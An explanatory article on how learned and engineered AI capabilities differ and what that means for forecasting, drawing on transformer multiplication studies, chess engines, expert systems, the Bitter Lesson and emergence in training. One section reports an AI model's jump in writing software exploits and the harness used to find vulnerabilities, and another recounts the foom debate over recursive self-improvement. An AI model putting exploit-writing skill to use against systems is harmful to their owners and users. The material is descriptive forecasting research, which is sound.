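# Learned and engineered capabilities in AI systems, and what the difference means for forecasting

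## What it means for a capability to be learned or engineered

A capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is engineered if people build it in, as rules, program code or a component chosen for the purpose. It is learned if it forms during training, an automatic process that adjusts the numbers inside a model over many examples to improve its output. A learned capability is stored in those numbers, and no human specified how it works. Most AI products of the 2020s contain both kinds. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude combines a trained language model with ordinary software that passes text to the model, stores the conversation and runs tools such as a search engine or a calculator.

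Whether an AI system's ability was learned or engineered matters to anyone who has to plan for it. Engineers who write a component start with a description of what it should do, but developers of large language models test for most abilities only after training, according to an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). This raises the questions of how learned and engineered capabilities differ in how they arise, how that difference affects forecasts of AI progress, and what can still change in a system after its release.

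### Training and its vocabulary

A neural network is a very long mathematical formula that turns an input into an output. Its weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers in that formula. A large language model has billions or trillions of them. They start out random, and nobody sets them by hand afterwards. As CSET points out, programmers do not enter the fact that apples grow on trees or the rule that "bring" takes an object, but trained models learn both.

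Training changes the weights by repeating a loop. The network receives an example and produces an output, and a formula compares that output with the desired one to give the loss, a number that grows with the error. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is the next token, which is a word or part of one. If the model gave the actual next token a probability *p*, the loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 3.0 for one in twenty. The training program then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Sean Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, compares the weights to the temperature knob of a shower, which you turn a little at a time until the water is right.

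Developers usually train models in stages. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict text or other data from very large collections. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a judge scores each attempt with a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

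A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model that manages its prompts, memory, tools and sequence of actions. Both affect what counts as a capability, which strictly means a task that a system can do at a stated success rate under stated conditions. For example, a claim that a system can multiply needs to be as specific as "it multiplies two four-digit numbers correctly in 99 cases out of 100, without tools."

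### A test, applied to multiplication

An ability is engineered if its developers can point to the specification that produces it, which may be a rule, a passage of code or a component somebody selected for the job. They can usually predict what a change to the specification will do. In a car, for example, somebody knows what each part is for, and a mechanic can swap a broken part for an identical one. An ability is learned if its developers can point only to a training method, a body of data and a test result.

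Suppose a user asks a chatbot for 4,831 × 7,296. In many products the model writes a short request to a calculator program, the harness runs the program, and the answer, 35,246,976, comes back into the conversation as text. The multiplication is engineered, because a programmer wrote the procedure and its correctness does not depend on the model's weights. The model learned through training to use the calculator and to copy the eight digits into the request correctly.

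The same answer can also come out of the weights alone. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied a case small enough to take apart. Their network was a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with only two layers and four attention heads per layer (attention heads are the components that let one position in a text draw on information at others). Its task was to multiply two four-digit numbers. Write the digits of the two factors as *a*₀, *a*₁, … and *b*₀, *b*₁, …, units first. Each digit *c*ₖ of the product then follows from three lines:

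- *s*ₖ = the sum of all products *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ for which *i* + *j* = *k*
- *c*ₖ = (*s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁) mod 10
- *r*ₖ = (*s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁) / 10, rounded down, with *r*₋₁ = 0

Here *r* is the carry. For 12 × 34 the sums are 8, 10 and 3; the 10 leaves a 0 and carries a 1, and the product is 408. A programmer could type these lines into a calculator, but the transformer never received them. In ordinary fine-tuning it was trained only on the factors and the finished product, and it ended below 1% accuracy. A larger version with 12 layers and eight heads did no better. The loss on the first two digits and the last fell to near zero almost at once, but the model never learned the middle digits, which depend on the most partial products and carries.

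A different training method brought the same small network to 100% accuracy. The training examples at first spelled out the intermediate steps (48, then 360, then the running sum 408), and the researchers removed some of these steps each round until only the factors and the answer remained. Bai and colleagues then examined the network and found that its first layer forms products of single pairs of digits and stores them at earlier positions in the text. The second layer collects the stored products needed for a given answer digit. In the network's internal coordinates, the ten digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with even digits on one pentagon and odd digits on the other. The researchers describe their reverse-engineering as partial. By the test above, this multiplication is learned, because they chose the examples and the schedule but had to find the storage scheme by experiment.

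A user who sees only a correct answer cannot tell whether the capability behind it was learned or engineered. For example, Bai and colleagues note in a footnote that some recent proprietary models that solve multi-digit multiplication may be using tools.

### "Discovered, not designed"

The small network's result for one sum also holds for commercial models, on a far larger scale. CSET describes the specifics of what a new model can do as "discovered, not designed". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that models work out their own strategies during training and that the company does not understand how they do most of what they do. A 2022 essay in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, argued that researchers who probe large trained systems to find out what they can do are practising something closer to biology than to engineering.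 It noted that civil engineers do not celebrate when a bridge turns out to have properties they never planned.

Language models are often described as "grown, not made". Trott, who has used this metaphor himself, thinks it works up to a point. A gardener chooses the soil, seeds and water but does not direct the plant's growth, and engineers likewise choose the data, architecture and training objective but do not specify the mechanisms that result. The metaphor also includes the human role in producing the models, which a comparison with, say, dark matter would not.

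Trott's reservation is that the metaphor does not convey what people fail to understand, or why. Developers know the training objective and procedure, and for open models anybody can inspect the final weights and every arithmetic operation that turns an input into a prediction. But nobody has a thorough account of which abilities the training will produce, and nobody can read off from the weights how they produce a given ability. For a toaster oven, somebody can explain both what it will be able to do and how it works. Trott would rather state the two gaps plainly than rely on the metaphor. Doing so also has a practical advantage, because one gap can close without the other. Bai and colleagues narrowed the gap about mechanism for one small network, but that does not by itself show which abilities the next large model will have.

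### Why the distinction is one of degree

CSET states that every ability of a neural network is emergent, and that people design only the network's simple structure and the training algorithm. This understates the designers' role, at least in arithmetic. After Bai and colleagues saw why ordinary fine-tuning failed to teach a network multiplication, they added a second term to the loss that rewarded the network for tracking the running partial sum. With this term, the network reached perfect accuracy without any worked steps in its training data. Training still set the weights, but people who understood multiplication had chosen which intermediate quantity the network should track.

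Designers can also help by changing how the problem is laid out. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the common diagnosis that multiplication is hard for networks because distant digits affect one another. Each step of the long multiplication taught in school involves only two digits and a carry, so the paper argues that the distance comes from writing the problem as a line of text, not from multiplication itself. Its evidence is a neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all apply the same small trained rule to their neighbourhood. The automaton has 321 parameters and multiplied without error at lengths up to 683 times those in its training. Whichever diagnosis is right, much of this success comes from the layout, which people chose.

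An engineered ability can also be inside a network's weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public contest for the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 test pairs. It has separate categories for weights produced by a general training algorithm and weights a person worked out analytically. By April 2026 the smallest hand-coded entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained entry 62. The hand-coded network can be smaller because a training algorithm doesn't have to be able to find its solution. The contest rules include a version of the test for engineered ability. The model is doing the addition if the same surrounding code could be used for a different task by swapping in other weights, but the code is doing it if it pairs up digits or passes the carry along.

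A capability stored in a model's weights is not always learned, and developers may have planned for a capability that is. Classical chess programs are near the engineered end of the scale, and a language model's ability to tell which sentences are plausible is near the learned end. For anything in between, it is useful to know which parts people specified and which parts came from training.

### Targets and by-products

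Learned abilities also differ in whether anyone was trying to produce them. The small transformer learned to multiply because multiplication was its training task. Much of what a language model can do was not a training target. The model is pre-trained to predict the next word, and in the process it becomes sensitive to whether a sentence is grammatical, whether an event is plausible, and even what a character in a story knows. Trott calls such abilities by-products. He imagines a machine of cogs and levers that people train to emit the right patterns of exhaust fumes, and which turns out, to their surprise, to be able to drive. He also cautions that it is hard to tell whether a model that passes a test of, say, grammar really has the capacity the test is meant to measure.

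The difference matters for foresight because a developer who trains for a skill has at least decided to look for it, while a skill that emerges as a by-product can appear when nobody is checking for it. Computer security offers an example of each, although both may be examples of the same kind.

By OpenAI's account, reported in IT Brief UK, the company used targeted training to teach GPT-5.3-Codex, its coding model of February 2026, to identify software vulnerabilities, the flaws through which attackers get in. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to exploit such flaws. It announced that model on April 7, 2026 and released it only to selected partners, largely because of its skill at these attacks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on flaws in the Firefox browser. An earlier model,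 Claude Opus 4.6, produced working exploits (programs that use a flaw to take unauthorised control) twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and argue that the improvements that help a model patch a flaw also help it exploit one.

In an essay he labelled highly speculative, and with no inside information, the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed instead that Mythos Preview was probably the first model to undergo serious reinforcement learning on cyberattacks. He argued that the task suits the method almost perfectly. Checking whether an attack succeeded is far easier than devising one, so the reward is simple to define, and there is abundant real software to practise on. Anthropic had also already built isolated test environments for its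 coding models, and it could easily have turned the security tests it regularly ran in its safety audits into training tasks. Millidge also cited the pattern of scores, which showed huge gains on cyber tasks, substantial gains on software engineering and smaller gains almost everywhere else. In his experience, more pre-training improves everything modestly, while a much larger gain in one area usually means that the developer trained the model specifically for it.

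The argument from suitability shows only that Anthropic could have trained for the skill. The pattern of scores is better evidence that it did, though a general improvement can also produce a spike. Writing an exploit takes many steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 70% of the time, the whole chain succeeds in about 3% of attempts; at 95% per step, it succeeds in about 60%. The two accounts also partly agree, since Millidge himself holds that skill at software engineering gave the model the foundation it needed. The word "explicitly" in Anthropic's statement leaves open the possibility that the model was trained on related tasks, such as finding and fixing bugs, which would carry over to attack.

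Outsiders cannot determine where the jump in the model's cyber capabilities came from, because the evidence is inside the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Its account of the later stages mentions "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" towards the values in the company's published constitution for Claude, but lists no training tasks. Independent tests measure the size of the jump, not its source. Britain's AI Security Institute found a step up over earlier models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them about writing exploits, and puts the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. A list of the reinforcement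 learning tasks, or scores for the same model before and after post-training, would help considerably in identifying the source.

If the skill is a by-product of better coding, every developer that builds a good enough coding model will get it, whether or not the developer wants it, and a forecast of coding ability is also a forecast of attack ability. If the skill came from targeted training, a developer can decide whether to pursue it, but model size is less of a barrier. Millidge drew this conclusion and expected existing open models, with similar training, to reach comparable skill within about a year.

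### Capability and power

The same model also illustrates the difference between capability and power. Power is what a system can bring about in use, given its capabilities, tools, access, computation and the number of copies at work. Carlini and colleagues used a simple harness to search for vulnerabilities. It ran the model in a container cut off from the internet, with the source code of the program under study and a paragraph of instructions that amounted to a request to find a vulnerability. Many copies ran in parallel, each focused on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to hold interesting bugs. A final copy filtered out trivial reports. On the operating system OpenBSD, a thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and found a 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody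 could have known beforehand which run it would be. The model's capability should be measured on a single run, because the thousand runs were an exercise of power that depended on a budget as well as on the model's weights.

Learned and engineered capabilities are easy to confuse in the public record. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations and found them 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just as Mythos Preview reached its partners. Some of that rise may come from spending rather than from a greater ability to find flaws. The partner programme came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. In curl,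 a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI therefore regards the gain in finding flaws on a fixed budget as uncertain, though it considers the gain in writing exploits clear.

A model's power can also fall while its capability stays the same. Anthropic limited what Mythos Preview could bring about in the world by restricting it to selected partners, without changing the model's weights. Wider access, a larger budget or a better harness would raise its power just as directly.

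## How designed capabilities were built and how their growth was forecast

Chess is the best-documented case of an engineered capability. People wrote the programs' knowledge by hand for about half a century while rating lists tracked the results. The record shows how well anyone could forecast such a capability, and what changed when a trained network replaced some of the handwritten knowledge.

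### A chess program, step by step

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) described the design that strong programs followed for decades. The program lists the legal moves, usually about 30. For each move it lists the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those, and so on, which produces a tree of continuations. Shannon estimated that a full game has about 10¹²⁰ variations, so no computer can follow every branch to the end. Instead, the program stops after a few moves and scores the positions it has reached.

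The score comes from an evaluation function, a formula that estimates which side stands better. Shannon's example counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and subtracts Black's total from White's. It takes off half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth for each legal move available. The king counts 200, so that checkmate outweighs everything else. Suppose White has an extra knight, Black has two extra pawns, White has one more weak pawn than Black, and White has 34 legal moves to Black's 28. The score is

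3 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.6 = +1.1,

which puts White ahead by about a pawn. The piece values are chess players' rules of thumb. The half and the tenth were Shannon's own rough estimates.

To choose a move, the program works backwards through the tree, assuming that each side picks its best option. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. Later programs used alpha-beta pruning to avoid much of this work. Once such a program has found that the first move secures +1, it can reject the second move as soon as it finds one reply that holds the score below +1, and it skips the other replies.

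Scores are unreliable in the middle of an exchange. A player who has just captured a queen looks nine points ahead, even if the opponent recaptures on the next move. Programs therefore follow captures and checks until the position is quiet, and only then apply the formula.

Programmers can read and change every one of these parts. If a program leaves its king exposed, they add a term for king safety. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists what the open-source program Stockfish scored in 2016, including trapped pieces, pawn structure, king safety and the advantage of having both bishops. Stockfish's developers set the weight of each term partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, so even in this classical program, a small part came from fitting numbers to results.

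### Deep Blue and the forecast from speed

Exhaustive search, in which a chess program considers every move to a fixed depth, became very successful from the 1970s onwards with alpha-beta pruning, as Chess Programming Wiki's *Type A Strategy* recounts. Shannon had wrongly expected such a program to be slow and weak, and he preferred one that looked only at plausible moves.

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined exhaustive search with a great deal of chess knowledge written in by people. It ran on a 30-node supercomputer with 16 purpose-built chess chips per node and searched about 200 million positions a second on average. Its chip designer, Hsu (1999), writes in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, but that speed was secondary. The designers wanted to include every evaluation term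 they could find in chess books, add terms for the known weaknesses of computer players, and leave room for external hardware to address any new weaknesses.

Hsu then forecast that a new design on a finer manufacturing process would search about 30 million positions a second, and that one such chip might allow a desktop computer to beat the world champion. He reasoned that a faster chip would let the program search deeper and that deeper search would make it play better. Researchers had measured both effects, and *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected the estimates. A sixfold increase in speed lets a program search one level deeper. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other and found that each level was worth about 200 Elo points.

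Elo is a rating scale on which the difference *d* between two players predicts the stronger one's average score, counting a draw as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A rating lead of 200 points predicts a score of 76%. At Thompson's figure of 200 points per level, each doubling of speed adds about 77 points. That figure held only between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and each extra level added fewer points above that range. Hsu's forecast essentially came true, though without his chip. Stockfish's release notes for version 18 (2026) describe it as stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware.

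### Expert systems and the price of a rule

Outside games, the most ambitious engineered systems were expert systems, which store specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON to turn customers' orders into complete specifications. A rule might add a disk controller to any order that contained a disk drive but no controller. The program found a rule whose conditions matched the order so far, applied it, and repeated this until the specification was complete. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

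XCON needed constant maintenance. The version that DEC received in 1980 had about 750 rules. Soloway and colleagues (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, counted 6,200 after seven years and reported that about half changed every year and that the program was becoming harder to change. Rules also affect one another. In the example above, other rules have to provide the space and power that the new controller needs. The number of pairs that might interact rises with the square of the number of rules, from about 281,000 for 750 rules to about 19 million for 6,200. Most of those pairs never interact, but anyone who edits a rule has to find the rules that interact with it.

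An expert system also can't help with problems its rules don't cover. *Common Sense Reasoning*, an account of the Cyc project, gives the example of a program full of rules about skin diseases, which is useless outside that field because it lacks even the general knowledge that inanimate objects don't get diseases.

Cyc was an attempt to supply that general knowledge. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) named brittleness and the amount of labour as the main limits on large programs, and proposed to overcome both by writing down common sense. A typical entry, in ordinary words, is that a person who owns something owns all its parts. They planned to build the knowledge base over about ten years. Lenat (1995) recalled that the hand-entered knowledge was supposed to reach a critical mass by the mid-1990s, after which the program could gather more through reading and machine learning.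 He also wrote that he and Shepherd had started in 1984 "knowing we had little chance of success".

The handover did not happen on that schedule. In *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), Doug Lenat's company Cycorp described 35 years of painstaking work on tens of millions of rules. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, point out that Cyc's users, unlike users of language models, can inspect each step behind its conclusions and trace where each piece of knowledge came from. They propose combining the two kinds of system. Interest outside Cycorp has been lukewarm, though. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's closed code and the rise of deep learning may be among the reasons.

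Because people build engineered systems part by part, a forecaster can list the missing parts, estimate the labour each will take, and add the expected gain from faster hardware. This worked well in chess because programmers knew most of the parts and could test each change. Lenat also had a list, with entries such as causality, time, intention and belief, but nobody knew how many rules each would need. In Go, nobody could write one of the parts on the list, so an estimate of the labour it would take meant little. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on learning in games, says that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn that knowledge.

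### What the trends measured

Where programmers knew the parts of a capability, progress was regular. Grace found that chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Estimates of how much of that gain came from better hardware were very noisy but consistent with about half. Her figures for other fields show a similar pattern.

| Field | Improvement | Contribution of hardware |
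|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 50 Elo points a year over four decades | about half |
| Go | about one stone of handicap a year over three decades | about half |
| Physics simulations | varied | roughly half |
| Factoring large numbers | record grew by 5.5 digits a year over two decades | unclear; computing power grew 10,000-fold |
| Mixed integer programming (a kind of optimisation) | some programs doubled in speed each year | none; comparison on modern hardware |

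Overall, better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Most improvements were small, and together they produced fairly smooth progress from year to year.

Progress was sometimes uneven. Nearly all the gain in chess after 2006 came in one jump around 2008, when the program Deep Rybka 3 took the lead. One of the main rating lists moved to faster computers at the same time, which made the jump look larger on that list than elsewhere. Grace also warned that people tend to report on fields where progress is fast and easy to measure, so her figures are probably too high. AI Impacts, a research group that republished the figures, added that progress in machine learning had sped up since 2013.

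A later test compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* estimates that a good home computer became about eight times faster in that period. Running the old program on the faster machine closed 30–50% of the rating gap, depending on the estimate of the gap. The old program needed 32 times the computing power to match the new one.

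These percentages do not measure two independent causes, because programmers write for the machines of their day. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem. A new program might beat an old one with 1% of the old machine's computing power, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new machine's power to compete. The software improved a hundredfold by the first comparison and ten-thousandfold by the second. A forecaster who adds a hardware trend to a software trend assumes that each would have continued without the other.

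The trends also depend on computing power that grows exponentially. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) examined chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. It found that the amount of computing power designers bought had grown faster than hardware improved, and it predicts that further gains will become hard to afford as Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, breaks down. A rating trend also starts only when there is a program to rate. OpenAI notes a similar limit in its own efficiency measurements. The breakthrough that first creates a capability may reduce the computing power required from an impossible amount to a large one, and a trend fitted afterwards omits that reduction.

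### A learned evaluation inside a designed search

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind replaced the hand-written evaluation altogether. Its program AlphaZero used a neural network that took in a position and produced two things, a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of the result. It began with random weights and learned only from games against itself. After each game, training adjusted the weights to reduce

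loss = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

where *z* is the actual result (−1, 0 or +1), **π** holds the search's preferences among the moves, **p** the network's probabilities for them, and θ the weights. The first term penalises bad predictions of the result. The second pulls the network's choice of moves towards the choice that the search made after looking ahead, and the third keeps the weights small. The improved network then guided the search in the next games.

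AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. It used 5,000 specialised processors to play the training games and 64 more to train the network. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the other 72. It searched 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because the network directed its search to promising positions. The programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the match did not compare their software alone.

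People still supplied AlphaZero with the rules of the game, the search procedure, the encoding of the board and the network's layout. But they left out one piece of knowledge that its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had used, which is that a Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected. AlphaZero still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, by 60 games to 40.

A forecaster who watched only the ratings would have seen a modest jump in chess. AlphaZero's 64% score corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, or two years of progress at the rate Grace had measured, though frequent draws at this level compress rating differences. In shogi (Japanese chess), AlphaZero scored 91% against the program Elmo, a lead of about 400 points. Shogi programs had only recently begun to beat human champions, so the hand-built programs were probably less mature than those in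 chess. The size of a new method's rating jump depends partly on how good the old methods have become.

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers combined designed and learned parts by adding a small neural network, called NNUE, to score positions within the existing alpha-beta search. The network had learned from the scores that a moderately deep search gave to millions of positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the network scored 63% in 60,000 test games against the hand-written evaluation, a lead of about 93 Elo points. It achieved this even though the program examined only about half as many positions a second, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*.

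For a time the program used both methods, with the network for balanced positions and the old formula for the rest. The developers deleted the formula in August 2023, when it was about 250 points weaker, according to Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. They continued to design other parts of the program. In Stockfish 18, they gave the network new inputs that mark which pieces are under threat and refined the search. In Stockfish 19, they added inputs for pairs of pawns. Each of these releases gained up to about 45 points over the one before, partly because of better training.

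The network sped up the trend but did not change it drastically. In the developers' own tests, Stockfish 14 was at least 400 points ahead of the version from five years earlier, or 80 points a year. Version 12, the first release with the network, accounted for about 130 of those points. The remaining gain averages roughly 54 points a year, close to the old rate.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and a reply

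Drawing on cases like these, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computation have ended up ahead of methods built on human knowledge, "and by a large margin". In his account, researchers usually work as if their computing power will stay fixed, which makes adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But computing gets cheaper, and over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more of it becomes available. Methods that can use it, chiefly search and learning, then overtake those that cannot.

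Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop trying to write them down and build only methods that can discover them. If he is right, forecasters should pay less attention to which parts are missing and more to the supply of computation. This is the idea behind scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and training compute.

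The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), objecting that people still put their knowledge into these systems by designing the network architectures and assembling the data. Image-recognition networks, for example, apply the same filters across the whole picture because their designers know that an object can appear anywhere in it. Silver and colleagues acknowledge something similar for Go, which suits this kind of network particularly well because its rules are the same everywhere on the board.

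Chess gives some support to both Sutton and Brooks. The hand-written evaluation disappeared, as Sutton would have predicted, and AlphaZero won at Go without the symmetries. But Stockfish's developers were still finding useful inputs for the network in 2026, six years after they adopted it. The two positions differ most clearly over whether such additions will matter less as computation grows. Sutton's argument implies that they will, but not when, and a company that has to release a product this year may gain more from Brooks's kind of work. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that Sutton's lesson keeps proving right but asks how wide a range of problems it applies to. Chess has exact rules and an unambiguous winner, which make it unusually well suited to search and learning.

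### Many pieces or a few insights

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Grace's study, wanted it to provide evidence on whether an AI system that improves itself could set off an "intelligence explosion". The economist Robin Hanson and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is a nickname for a very fast rise in ability.

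Yudkowsky thought that general intelligence depends on a small number of deep insights. Human and chimpanzee brains are similar in design, and evolution had little time to make them differ, yet humans can do vastly more. A few changes to a general design can therefore have enormous effects. An AI system able to work on its own design could find such changes one after another, each making the next easier, and a single project might far surpass the rest of the world in a very short time.

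Hanson thought that a mind's usefulness comes mostly from a huge stock of knowledge and modest tools, which many people build up and share. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view as expecting AI progress to be more like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with each invention providing a starting point for others over decades. Cyc fitted this view well. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores the two men's predictions, says that Hanson considered Cyc promising and Yudkowsky did not.

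Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. AlphaZero also supports his view, because a single method with almost no game-specific knowledge surpassed the best programs in three games within a day. Language models partly support it, since nearly all of them share one fairly simple design, the transformer.

Hanson's best evidence is that chess programs improved by small steps for decades, and even the switch to learned evaluation gained only as much as a few years of ordinary progress. Ideas also spread quickly between groups. Stockfish's developers adopted NNUE from shogi programmers, and they train its newer networks on positions scored by a rival program, Leela Chess Zero. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3, though GPT-4 also used much more computation.

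The debate tied the number of insights a capable system needs to how suddenly its abilities would arrive, but these have turned out to be separate questions. A method based on a few insights can still improve gradually if it needs ever more data and computation to deliver its results. Hanson was right that a capable system needs an enormous amount of content, but systems now acquire most of it through training. To predict how suddenly abilities will arrive, forecasters therefore have to consider how fast data and computation can grow, as well as how many ideas are missing.

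Yudkowsky's feedback loop is harder to judge from games. AlphaZero improved by learning from its own play, and its gains shrank as it went on. It passed Stockfish after 300,000 training steps, and after another 400,000 it was only about 100 points ahead, although the compressed scale understates the difference. But Yudkowsky had in mind a system that could change its own learning method, whereas people fixed AlphaZero's in advance.

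## How abilities form in training, and why some appear suddenly

AlphaZero was trained only to win games, and its developers could track its rating from hour to hour. A language model is pre-trained only to lower its loss, which usually falls smoothly, but individual abilities often appear suddenly. Some are missing for most of a training run and then appear within a short stretch of it. Others are missing from every small model in a family but present in the largest. Since 2022, researchers have disputed whether these jumps are real or result from how the tests are scored. Experiments that repeat the same training with many random seeds now support a third answer, in which chance plays a large part.

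### Inside one training run

In each round of the training loop, the program averages the loss over a batch of text and then changes every weight *w*, in the simplest version by this rule:

new *w* = old *w* − step size × slope

Each training step adjusts every weight *w* according to a slope, which is the rate at which the average loss would rise if *w* increased a little. This rule contains no reference to copying, counting or any other skill. The Pythia models, a family of small open language models, went through 143,000 steps of about two million tokens each.

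An average over so many predictions can hide a sudden change. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a skill, and the loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0.5 when the model learns the skill. The average loss then falls by 0.00045, too little to notice on a graph.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual skills through Pythia's training. It used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each size. The runs of each size differed in their random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights. Each run saved 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights. In one task, the model was given the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, and it passed if it ranked 9 as the most likely next token.

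All ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters passed by the end of training. At smaller sizes, some runs passed and others never did, despite having the same design and number of steps. The successful runs acquired the skill at very different times, and larger models acquired it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability that the model gave to the 9 stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Because probability is a continuous measure, a pass mark can't have created this jump, though a logarithmic scale would show any slow progress before it more clearly.

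Three other tasks gave similar results. The models had to complete a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continue a numbered list, and work out whether a sentence required "John" or "Mary" next. Baherwani and colleagues take these findings as support for other researchers' proposal that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small skills, each learned abruptly.

### Attention patterns as a bottleneck

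The researchers traced the jumps to the transformer's attention heads. At each position *i*, a head gives every position *j* up to that point a share *a*ᵢⱼ, and the shares add up to 1. The head then passes on a weighted average of the information *v*ⱼ that it reads at those positions:

output at *i* = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ

The full set of shares is the head's attention pattern for that text. Training adjusts the weights the head uses to calculate a new pattern for each text, rather than storing the pattern.

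The repetition task needs at least two patterns that work together. One head attends from each token to the token before it, so each position holds a record of the previous token. At the final 8, another head can use these records to find the earlier position that also follows an 8, and copy the 9 from that position. Before the jump, both heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text.

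To test whether the patterns caused the jump, the researchers copied them into an earlier checkpoint. They ran the task through the first checkpoint that passed and recorded each head's pattern. Then they ran it through the previous checkpoint, which had failed, and forced one head at a time to use its later pattern, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer, then imposed the patterns of the top 16 together. This recovered most of the difference in performance between the two checkpoints. The earlier checkpoint mainly lacked the right places to attend to, and already had nearly everything else it needed for the task.

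This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing, but it concerns single examples. The researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the example under study, and different examples of the same task became solvable at different times. In the largest models, pairs of copying examples shared an average of 23% of their combined top heads, compared with about 5% for heads picked at random. A "skill" in this sense therefore depends partly on heads shared across examples and partly on heads specific to each example.

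### Why a pattern can be hard to find

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built a task that has one. In their sparse linear map, the input is 16 random bits, and each of the 16 output bits depends on three of them. An output bit is 1 if an odd number of its three input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if an output depends on bits 2, 7 and 11, and these are 1, 0 and 1, the output is 0. The choice of three differs between outputs but stays fixed throughout training, and the model has to learn it.

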